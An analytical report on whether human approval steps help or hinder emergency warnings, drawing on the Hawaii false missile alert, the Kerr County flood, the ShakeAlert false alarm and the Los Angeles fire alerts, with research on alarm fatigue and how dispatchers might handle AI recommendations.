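Sociologists who study disasters have long doubted that a command structure from the fire service suits every emergency. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined the system's use in search and rescue and concluded that it works best when the responders already form a community and the demands are routine for them. It works less well where new groups and unplanned ways of working form, as they do after most large disasters. Volunteers, hospitals and neighbours haven't trained together and may not accept that they have a place in the hierarchy.

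The best evidence in the system's defence comes from an earlier study, *The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001), which found that a large California fire department was much more flexible than its charts suggested. Commanders added parts of the structure as they needed them, people switched roles, and authority could move temporarily to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews improvised, but within limits they shared through training and a common understanding of the goal.

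The two studies can be reconciled. Firefighters can improvise safely within the system because they know each other's methods, which responders in a large disaster often do not. An official can therefore leave a trained crew to act on a stated objective with more confidence than she could have in a group assembled that morning. Under the federal standards, commanders should give subordinates freedom, which presupposes that the subordinates are competent. When they are not, a superior has more reason to want to approve individual acts, although in a fast emergency there may be no time to do so.

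### Where an AI recommendation would enter

Under the 2026 federal standards, the incident commander's duties include approving the incident action plan but not a step for approving a machine's recommendation. The standards describe the commander as one person responsible for everything on the incident, and software can't take that position. An AI system would have to supply one of the decisions that people already make, and which one it supplies determines how much time there is to check it.

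AI recommendations would be easiest to review in the planning staff's work. If software drafts tomorrow's assignments, the commander has hours to question them, and the section supervisors can object at the morning briefing. But a plan contains dozens of assignments, and a commander who approves them all together can miss a bad one. The crew that receives it may be the first to notice, so the crew's right to refuse it matters more than the commander's approval of the plan.

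Software could also serve as a lookout. The crew has already agreed to leave when the fire crosses the ridge, so a camera system that reports the crossing recommends nothing new. A false report would interrupt some work, but people could die if the system missed the crossing, so the crew would still want a person watching. According to the pocket guide, lookouts should be experienced, competent and trusted, and a camera would have to prove reliable over many fires before crews trusted it.

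AI advice sent directly to crews fits poorly with the Incident Command System's rule that each person has one supervisor. Firefighters might get a message from an app to pull back while their supervisor is telling them to hold the line, which is the kind of conflict the rule exists to prevent. Sending the message to the supervisor instead would restore the chain of command but add a delay. Alternatively, the crew could treat the message as a warning from a colleague and decide for themselves whether to stay.

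*The Future of Emergency Management* (2026), from the consulting firm McChrystal Group, includes a story in which an AI advises a commander during a wildfire. The AI, which narrates the story, runs thousands of simulations of the fire and describes its job as making decisions "so clear that she moves without hesitation". It denies telling her what to do, but a commander who never hesitates has no time to compare the advice with what she sees, and would probably follow a wrong recommendation just as readily. The story is an illustration and isn't evidence of how real commanders would behave.

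Much of the recent work on AI in incident management is research or advice rather than official rules. For a Department of Homeland Security research programme, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) looked at emergency operations centres, the rooms away from the scene where officials coordinate support. It asked emergency managers what they need, ran exercises and looked for places where AI might help. The Markle Foundation's *AIDE Report* (2026) favours AI that improves decisions while "keeping humans in the loop". Under the Incident Command System, that phrase could refer to the administrator who sets the limits, the commander who approves the plan or the supervisor at the scene, and they have very different amounts of time to decide.

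Giving software a defined place in the system would also require knowing how good it is. An administrator who delegates authority to a commander can check that person's grade, which reflects training and experience on fires of a certain difficulty. But in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found that emergency managers are choosing among many AI products with little standardised information about how well those products perform in the conditions of the job.

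## What have approval steps done in public warnings?

Under the Incident Command System, most urgent orders need nobody else's approval, but evacuation orders usually do, as do many other public alerts. Thousands or millions of people notice when one of these goes wrong, so investigators have reconstructed several failures almost minute by minute. The five cases here come from Hawaii, Texas, Nevada and Los Angeles County, California, which had two. None involved AI that recommends an action. People made the decisions in four cases, and in the Nevada case earthquake-detection software sent the alert by itself.

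A public warning can be delayed at three stages. Recognition delay is the time before anyone requests a warning, approval delay is the time the request waits for approval, and execution delay is the time from approval until the message is sent. Removing the approval step would eliminate only the approval delay.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced drill by phoning the three warning officers who had just come on shift and pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a missile. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script of a real alert and included the words "this is not a drill". The new shift's supervisor had misunderstood which officers the drill was for and wasn't in the room. Wiley (2018)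 gave this account in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies.

The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He picked the live missile alert from a drop-down menu that listed live and test messages together. When the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", he clicked "yes". At 8:07 people across the state received a phone alert to take shelter from an incoming missile.

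The prompt checked whether the officer intended to send the alert, which he did, but not whether a missile was coming. It could have caught only a misclick, and it was badly designed even for that, because it used the same wording for tests and live alerts and didn't show the text of the message. An officer who had picked the live alert by accident would have seen exactly the question he expected.

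For a while the FCC couldn't rule out such a slip, because the officer refused to be interviewed. In its final report, the FCC concluded that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A red screen showing the alert's full text might stop an officer who has picked the wrong line of a menu, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will confirm the alert.

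To check whether the threat was real, the officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert needed information that his colleagues had. They had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill, but no rule required him to ask anyone. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that sign-off by a second warning officer would have prevented the alert, because only the sender was mistaken.

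The FCC's finding is convincing for that morning but less reassuring about the next false alarm, because the second officer would have relied on the same phone call. If the recording had left out "exercise", both officers could have been wrong. Calling Pacific Command back would have been a better test, because the command knew all along that there was no launch. There was probably time to do so. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, which might leave 12 to 15 minutes after the first report. Asking someone at the next desk takes a few seconds, and a phone call takes perhaps a minute if somebody picks up.

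Once the officer had clicked, nobody else could stop the message. The phone companies and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds, and McGinnis explained that neither alert system gives them discretion to question what they receive. All that remained was to correct it, which took 38 minutes:

- 8:08: The sender's own phone sounded, and the staff realised that the alert had gone to the public.
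- 8:09: The agency's director told the governor that it was false.
- 8:12: The agency cancelled the alert. This stopped further transmission but neither removed the message from phones nor told anyone that they were safe.
- 8:20: The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter.
- 8:24: The governor shared it. He said later that he hadn't known his Twitter password.
- 8:27: Staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems themselves.
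- 8:30: They rang FEMA, which runs the national gateway for alerts, and got through on the second try. Within 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed which type of message to use.
- 8:31: An official logged in and began to write the correction.
- 8:45: The correction went out to phones, televisions and radios.

The agency knew about its mistake within two minutes. It took another 18 minutes to begin discussing a correction over the alert systems, and 14 more to write and send one after FEMA had agreed. The conversation with FEMA was the closest thing to an approval step, and it took less than a minute. Most of the delay arose because the agency had never considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure for one and no message ready. Calls from the public also jammed its phone lines while staff were phoning people to say that the alarm was false.

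Hawaii has since written a correction template and decided that two officers must validate every alert and test. The FCC planned to recommend a second person only for high-impact alerts that reach much of the population.

### Kerr County, Texas, 4 July 2025

The Guadalupe River was flooding at 4:22 a.m. when a volunteer fire chief asked the sheriff's dispatchers to send a CodeRED alert, which goes to people who have signed up for the county's warnings. A dispatcher replied, "we have to get that approved with our supervisor". More than 100 people died in the county that day, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic. Early reports said the alert went out about 90 minutes after the request, which made the approval step look like a deadly bureaucratic delay.

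According to later testimony at a legislative hearing in Kerrville, however, a sergeant approved the request one minute after it came in, and the alert went out about 40 minutes after that (The Texas Tribune, *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep as July*). Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* reports that the alert was sent at 5:01, so approval took one minute of the 39-minute total and sending the alert took the other 38.

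The 90-minute figure dates from before the hearing, when the sheriff still would not say when the alerts had gone out, so journalists presumably counted to when people reported receiving a message. If so, both figures can be right, because a mass alert may reach some phones long after the system starts sending it. The approval took a minute at most under either figure.

Two dispatchers were on duty. By 3:30 water was covering the roads and a family on a roof was asking for a helicopter. A caller from Camp Mystic asked for evacuation at 3:57, and at some point a deputy reported hearing children screaming in the river. The people who had to send the alert were overloaded because they were also answering these calls and working the radio, and a faster response from the sergeant wouldn't have helped.

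The approval step may still have delayed the alert by more than the one minute between request and approval. If the dispatcher had been free to send the alert at 4:22, she might have done so immediately. Because she had to ask, she had to set the task aside and come back to it later, with more calls waiting. The testimony doesn't settle whether this added to the delay, but if it did, a log with only "requested 4:22, approved 4:23" wouldn't show it.

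It is hard to see what the approval could have caught. The sergeant had about a minute to judge a request from a fire chief who was dealing with the flood. The request was also right, so the best decision was to agree at once. If the rule existed to prevent false or badly targeted alerts, we cannot tell from that night how well it worked.

Recognizing the emergency took much longer. The National Weather Service issued a flood warning at 1:14 a.m., more than three hours before the fire chief's request, and increasingly dire ones after that. The county judge, who in Texas heads the county's government and its emergency management, was asleep at a house near Austin. The emergency management coordinator was at home, ill and asleep, and the sheriff didn't hear from his chief deputy until 4:20. The first request for the alert came 25 minutes after the call from Camp Mystic, so even an instant message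 would have been late for some people on the river.

In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator had an "uneasy feeling", was up at midnight watching the weather, and had opened the county's emergency operations centre by 4 a.m. A county can't count on its coordinator being awake for every flood. Some Texas lawmakers at the hearing were interested in making a gauge reading a trigger point, so that alerts would go out automatically when a river rises. This would remove all three delays, provided the gauge was in the right place. Kerr County's coordinator testified that the rain had fallen in remote areas with few gauges.

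### ShakeAlert, 4 December 2025

ShakeAlert, the West Coast earthquake warning system operated by the US Geological Survey (USGS), issues alerts without human approval. It detects an earthquake from the first signals at nearby seismometers, estimates its size and sends the alert automatically. On 4 December 2025 it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert went to phones through the federal wireless alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems, and reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

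The software had misread data from five seismometers as one large event. According to USGS's preliminary analysis, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of the stations gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data-processing centres. The fourth had a broken seismometer. The fifth stood in a city and picked up local noise, which is common but rarely large enough to matter. The system's safeguards against signals like these weren't sufficient.

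Comparing several stations is a sensible check, since a lorry driving past one seismometer won't shake the next. But three of these five readings had a common cause, so they counted as three independent readings when they were closer to one. A second officer's check in Hawaii would have had the same weakness if that officer had heard the same misleading recording.

USGS lists "extremely rapid" detection and delivery as a requirement for earthquake alerts, which leaves no time for a person to approve each one. The waves that do most of the damage travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a town 70 kilometres from the epicentre after about 20 seconds. If detection takes 5 seconds and delivery to phones takes another 5, people in the town have 10 seconds to get under a table. A duty seismologist who took 10 seconds to look at the traces would use up all of that time, and anyone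 closer to the epicentre would feel the shaking before the alert arrived.

San Francisco is about 170 miles from Carson City, so the waves would have needed well over a minute to get there. A system could in principle alert the nearest towns at once and wait for more data before alerting distant ones. Software could do this extra check, since stations between Nevada and the coast would soon have shown that no waves were passing, and software can read their data faster than a person can. This is an inference from the distances, and USGS has not proposed such a system.

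Five members of Congress wrote to USGS that it had "quickly removed" the alert, and asked what checks take place before an alert reaches the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026 the agency was working to change how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the requirement for speed. In its account, the agency mentions no plan to add a human check.

### Altadena, January 2025

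Within three days, Los Angeles County issued one order late and sent an alert to the wrong people. The late order came during the Eaton Fire, which started in the mountains above Altadena on the evening of 7 January 2025. The fire killed 19 people, most of them west of Lake Avenue, a street that runs down through the town.

Commanders in the field decide which zones must evacuate. A representative of the county's emergency management office sits with them and relays the decision to the emergency operations centre, where staff write and send the alert. The times below come mostly from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

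| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, including zones east of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | A chief at the command post hears on the radio that the fire is moving west and sees that more zones must leave |
| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reports an entire block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
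| About 3:00 a.m. | The list of zones reaches the operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | Evacuation orders go out for zones west of Lake Avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front has crossed Lake Avenue |

The public order went out 67 minutes after the chief's realisation. Choosing the zones and getting the list to the operations centre took 42 minutes, and preparing and sending the orders took 25. Those 25 minutes were normal for the county. The after-action review it commissioned from McChrystal Group found that getting from a decision to a public alert took 20 to 30 minutes during the January fires, down from 30 to 60 minutes under the old system (Associated Press, 2025). There is no sign that anyone delayed the request between 2:18 and 3:25 to consider whether to grant it.

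The county's alert staff could not compensate when a commander had not yet seen the need for an alert. Extracts from Los Angeles County's published review show that the staff received no direction to send anything for this fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., because the fire department believed that every area at risk already had a warning or an order. The rules didn't make it easy for anyone else to step in. One of the review's main findings was that evacuation policies were outdated, unclear and contradictory about who does what (Los Angeles County, 2025).

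It is disputed whether commanders should have seen the need sooner. Citygate Associates found "no failure by Incident Command" and stressed that the orders went out before the fire front crossed Lake Avenue. The finding warrants some caution because the county hired the firm at the fire department's request, but the firm did check people's recollections against phone records, dispatch logs and satellite data. A state-commissioned timeline is less favourable. According to the Los Angeles Times, it records several radio calls from 10:22 p.m. onwards about fire spreading west towards Lake Avenue. The newspaper also reported signs of flames in west Altadena before 11 p.m.

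These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because embers were starting fires well ahead of the front. The front's position is therefore a poor test of whether the order was on time. A family whose house catches fire from an ember needs to leave as urgently as one whose house the front reaches, and the police officer reported a burning block 52 minutes before the order. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* page lists further reviews by the state auditor and the governor's office, and an investigation by the state attorney general.

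In one case, it is unclear whether anyone asked for approval at all. Fire staff in the field recalled suggesting to the command by phone, shortly before midnight, that the foothills of Altadena should evacuate all the way west to La Cañada. The command staff didn't recall this. A May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) added text messages sent minutes after the call. They name only two zones, both outside Altadena and already under evacuation orders. This makes it less likely that the suggestion was made, though people can say things on the phone that they don't repeat in a text. If someone did make it, nobody recorded a yes or a no. When a spoken request lapses, the effect is the same as a refusal, but no one has to take responsibility for it.

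The commanders also had poor information about the fire. The aircraft were grounded, and at 12:56 a.m. the operations chief stood in smoke and could see perhaps 50 to 75 yards, while the fire moved along a ridge 1,200 feet above. A National Guard programme called FireGuard was mapping the fire from satellites every 15 to 45 minutes, but the command didn't have the maps that night. The fire department has since adopted FireGuard, and Citygate Associates recommended assigning one specialist at a dangerous fire solely to gather intelligence and advise on whether the strategy is working.

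The most useful change may be a new rule that Nicchitta (2026) reported in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*. Whenever the fire department puts a zone under an evacuation order, the zones next to it now go into warning status, so those warnings are pre-approved. At 9:00 p.m. that night, the county ordered two zones immediately east of Lake Avenue to leave. Under the new rule, their neighbours across the street should have had a warning at about the same time, more than six hours before their own order. A warning isn't mandatory and wouldn't have moved everyone, and the rule will also warn many people whom the fire never reaches. But it doesn't depend on a commander noticing in the dark that the fire has turned.

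### The countywide alert, 9 January 2025

Two days after the Eaton Fire began, county staff wrote a warning for people near the Kenneth Fire in the San Fernando Valley. They sent it at 3:56 p.m., but it went to the whole county, which has about 10 million residents.

Staff had chosen the right area for the alert. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) said it knew of nothing on the screen that would have revealed the problem before sending. According to the Long Beach Post, a congressional report found that the outline of the target area never reached the federal alert system, and that Genasys, the company that supplies the software, did not tell the county that the outline was missing. Even a careful reviewer would have been right to approve the draft, because the error arose between approval and delivery to phones.

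The software now warns the operator when an alert is about to go to the entire county. This is a much better prompt than the one in Hawaii, because she can compare where the alert will go with where she meant to send it. However, Genasys traced the fault to one version of its interface but could never reproduce it, so it is uncertain whether the new warning would have appeared on 9 January. If the target area is lost after the software checks it, the operator will see nothing unusual.

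After the alert went out, staff noticed the mistake, cancelled the alert and sent a follow-up message. The correction came about 20 minutes after the alert, according to Government Technology. Phones kept receiving old alerts for days, probably because phone masts that had lost power were sending stored messages as they came back on. In an email quoted by Good Morning America, the county said that efforts to stop them had "been unsuccessful". The county handed its wireless alerts over to the state from 10 to 30 January while Genasys added safeguards and tested the system.

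### Time, checks and corrections compared

| Case | Time budget | Who could check what | Time to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Perhaps 12 to 15 minutes | Colleagues had heard "exercise"; Pacific Command knew there was no launch | 13 minutes on social media, 38 over the alert systems |
| Kerr County | Minutes, and already too late for some | A sergeant could judge the request but had little else to go on | 39 minutes from request to alert |
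| ShakeAlert | Seconds near the supposed epicentre, over a minute in San Francisco | No person; software compared stations, three of which shared a fault | Quick, according to members of Congress |
| Altadena | Nearly three hours until the front crossed, but none where embers had landed | Commanders had radio reports but no view from the air | 67 minutes from recognition to order |
| Countywide alert | Unclear; the message told people to prepare to leave | Staff could check the draft but not what phones would receive | About 20 minutes, with stray repeats for days |

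Hawaii is the only one of these cases in which an extra human check before sending would clearly have prevented the error, because other people in the room knew something the sender didn't. In Kerr County and Altadena, the public needed someone to request a warning sooner and then send it faster.

The faster an agency can correct a false alert, the weaker the case for checking alerts first, because checks also delay true ones. Suppose that half of the missile alerts about to be sent are false, and that a second officer takes 30 seconds to check each alert and catches 80 percent of the false ones. For every 100 alerts, she delays the 50 true ones by a total of 25 minutes and stops 40 false ones. If a false alert lasts 38 minutes, she prevents 1,520 minutes of false alarm, so her check is worthwhile unless a minute's delay to a real warning does more than about 61 times as much harm as a minute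 of false alarm. If the agency could correct a false alert in 3 minutes, that threshold would fall to about 5 times as much harm, and sending alerts without the check would be much easier to defend.

The calculation is crude because it treats every minute of a false alarm as equally harmful. Some people will hurt themselves in the first minute, and others will trust the next alert less however quickly the correction comes. But an agency can write its correction in advance, when it isn't short of time.

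## Why do people stop checking frequent alarms?

False public warnings like those in Hawaii and Nevada are rare, but a nurse in intensive care may hear well over a hundred alarms a day from a single bed, most of which need no action. Hospital researchers have counted these alarms, filmed the nurses who answer them and recorded how doctors respond to drug warnings. Their findings are relevant to dispatch centres because software that flags unusual calls will also be wrong much of the time.

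### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose that software screens 20,000 emergency calls, 100 of which involve the kind of event it is designed to detect. It raises alerts on 95 percent of those 100 calls and false alerts on 5 percent of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other calls | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| All calls | 1,090 | 18,910 | 20,000 |

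Only 95 of the 1,090 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of under 9 percent. The detector classifies 95 percent of the calls of each type correctly, but calls that can produce a false alert outnumber calls that can produce a true one by 199 to 1.

Of the 18,910 calls without an alert, only 5 are real events, or about one in 3,800. A dispatcher who learns from experience will therefore come to doubt the alerts and trust the system when it gives none.

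*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means holding back when it doesn't. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance and missed events should mainly reduce reliance, though experimental results differ on how separate these effects are. The dispatcher in this example has good reason for low compliance and high reliance. Low compliance could lead her to miss some of the 95 events that the software catches, and high reliance can turn into automation bias and lead her to miss the other five.

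### What nurses do about monitor alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco medical centre for 31 days. The 461 patients' monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

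Four nurse researchers judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 percent were false. That figure depends heavily on one patient, who accounted for 45 percent of the alarms. The patient's heart produced a weak electrical signal in six of the seven available readings, and the software undercounted the beats even though the seventh was strong enough to show them. The share of false alarms ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat.

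Even a true alarm may need no action. One patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 while the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Across the unit, monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 of these alarms were true. Twelve of those were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

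To measure how nurses respond to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not do, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put cameras in patients' rooms. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) covers 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. Only 13 percent of the alarms in intensive care, and 1 percent of those on an ordinary ward, required action. The researchers took the potentially critical alarms that sounded when no nurse or doctor was in the room and grouped them by how many alarms requiring no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

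| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. The averages also hide how widely response times varied on the ward. The observed median response there after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest alarms. But a quarter of the responses in the group with the most alarms took longer than 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest.

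A larger study at the same hospital had more favourable results. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, found that less than 1 percent of alarms needed action. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), the nurses took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of the 11,745 alarms, but reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. They responded more slowly as their shifts went on. No delay harmed a patient, and Bonafide said the nurses' intuition was correct.

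The nurses in this study ignored alarms selectively, presumably because they knew which alarms to expect from their patients. Slow responses to alarms overall are therefore weak evidence of a problem. It matters more whether people still respond faster to true alarms than to false ones.

Staff in three Swedish emergency departments also seem to have kept responding quickly to the most severe alarms when alarms were frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour would raise the median by less than a second for the most severe alarms but by about 21 seconds for the others.

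Part of the difference comes from the monitors, because staff must confirm a severe alarm by hand, while a less severe one stops by itself if the patient's readings return to normal. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true, or whether the person who pressed the button had assessed the patient. In interviews, some staff said people ignore alarms when they are busy or when the same patient keeps setting them off. One physician described colleagues who do nothing because they think the alarm is somebody else's problem.

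### Clicking past drug alerts

A drug alert is more like an approval request than a monitor alarm is. It appears while a doctor is ordering a medicine and warns of a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor must respond to it before continuing, and overriding it means going ahead with the order.

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts, except for warnings of a serious overdose, of which they overrode about a quarter. Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions.

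Some of these overrides are sound decisions. In one study that van der Sijs and her colleagues reviewed, experts who examined overrides of valid alerts agreed with the doctor 95.6 percent of the time. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the combination safely for years, or that there is no good alternative. In three studies, harm followed between 2 and 6 percent of overrides. Preventable harm, measured in two of these studies, followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one and none in the other.

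A high override rate could mean that doctors weigh each alert and reject most, or that they no longer read them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, investigated what makes people accept fewer alerts. They analysed 326,203 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York over three and a half years.

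Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower when the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode a repeat of it for the same patient 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for those who had accepted the first alert. The repeated overrides may have been a reflex, or a sensible decision because nothing about the patient had changed. The records don't show which, and they can't rule out that the patient's condition had changed and the doctor had failed to notice.

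Doctors' own accounts suggest that they dismiss some alerts by reflex. In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76 percent of physicians found alerts helpful, but 55 percent admitted dismissing them without reading them. Timing contributes. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to deal with an alert about something else. A dispatcher who gets an approval request while typing an address is likely to react the same way.

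### Matching the response to the odds

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a controlled experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

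Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who answers a random 75 percent is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and misses a quarter of the real events. In the case of the 20,000 calls, a dispatcher who used probability matching would answer about 95 of the detector's 1,090 alerts, and only about 8 of those would be real.

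It is still unclear how common matching is, meaning that people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10 and 90 percent of the time. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates resembled matching. But the averages combined students who ignored almost every alarm with others who answered many or all of them, and 35 of the 56 used an all-or-nothing strategy. A dispatch centre that looks only at its average response rate could overlook a few dispatchers who ignore every alert.

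### Evidence against a simple "cry wolf" effect

Ancker and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that people stop responding to alarms simply because false ones wear them out. If that were the reason, people would respond well to a new alarm and then less and less as false ones accumulated. Only one of the six newly introduced reminders in the study showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was a flu vaccination reminder, and its decline probably reflects patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and doctors already accepted so few alerts that there was limited room for a further drop.

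The students in the chemical plant experiment could not check an alarm. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 other students a display that always showed whether the alarm was true. Using it took about eight seconds, and in that time the students could not work on a second task that also earned them money. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 percent of alarms were true, the students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98 percent of the time.

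Because of all this checking, students in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true completed about a fifth less of their other work than students in the first experiment. When a third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, most students still checked, and only 3 out of 60 ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, which did affect how much the chance to check helped.

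This is mostly good news for dispatchers. A dispatcher who can hear the caller can test a cardiac arrest alert by asking about the patient's breathing, and will probably keep asking even if most alerts are false. But the students spent less than an hour in a laboratory with a display that was never wrong, while a dispatcher may be in the tenth hour of a shift with other calls waiting. Outside the laboratory, checks can also mislead. In San Francisco, some false alarms for ventricular fibrillation came from interference in six of the seven heart readings, and the bedside monitor often did not display the seventh. When it didn't, a nurse who looked at the screen would have seen what looked like a dying patient's heartbeat, and would have had to print all seven readings to discover the mistake.

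### Does cutting the number of alarms help?

If people miss true alarms because there are too many false ones, removing the false ones should help. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed work in intensive care and found that programmes combining several measures were associated with fewer alarms that need no action and with safer monitoring. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reported that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay before sounding would have prevented most of them. The same delay would be much more harmful in a dispatch centre, where it could use up all the time allowed for a cardiac arrest alert.

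It is less clear that people pay more attention to the remaining alarms. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after it withdrew irrelevant drug alerts. Some of this modest drop would have occurred even if nobody had changed their behaviour, because the hospital had removed the alerts that people were most likely to override. The hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, so doctors had evidently been making the same decisions with or without those alerts. This is a good reason to remove them, but it doesn't show that doctors then read the others more carefully.

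New technology can also bring back frequent alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them, such as interruptions and extra work. Some hospitals turned the alarms off.

### From alarms to approval requests

When a tired nurse ignores a monitor alarm, the patient's treatment doesn't change. A tired dispatcher can't always ignore an approval request, because it may stay on her screen until she answers it. The quickest way to get back to the caller is to click "accept", and then the action goes ahead. The same fatigue could therefore lead nurses to miss events that need a response and dispatchers to approve wrong recommendations.

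| | Monitor alarm | Drug alert | Approval request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine proposes | Look at the patient | Reconsider the order | Take an action |
| Easiest response | Ignore it | Click past it | Click "accept" |
| What happens then | Nothing changes | The doctor's own order goes ahead | The software's action goes ahead |
| When this does harm | The alarm was true | The warning was right | The recommendation was wrong |

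This comparison is an inference, since none of the studies above gave the same people both alarms and approval requests. It also depends on how the screen works. If a dispatcher can leave a cardiac arrest alert like the one tried in Copenhagen unanswered and carry on with the call, it is an alarm in this sense, and fatigue would lead to missed arrests. A box asking her to confirm that a caller with stomach pain should go to the non-urgent line is an approval request, and fatigue would lead her to send the caller there without checking.

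The drug alerts give the inference some support, because they show that people will dismiss a message thousands of times, often without reading it, when one click returns them to their work. But the doctors were overriding the machine's advice to do what they had already decided, whereas a dispatcher who clicks "accept" is following the advice, perhaps without having decided anything herself.

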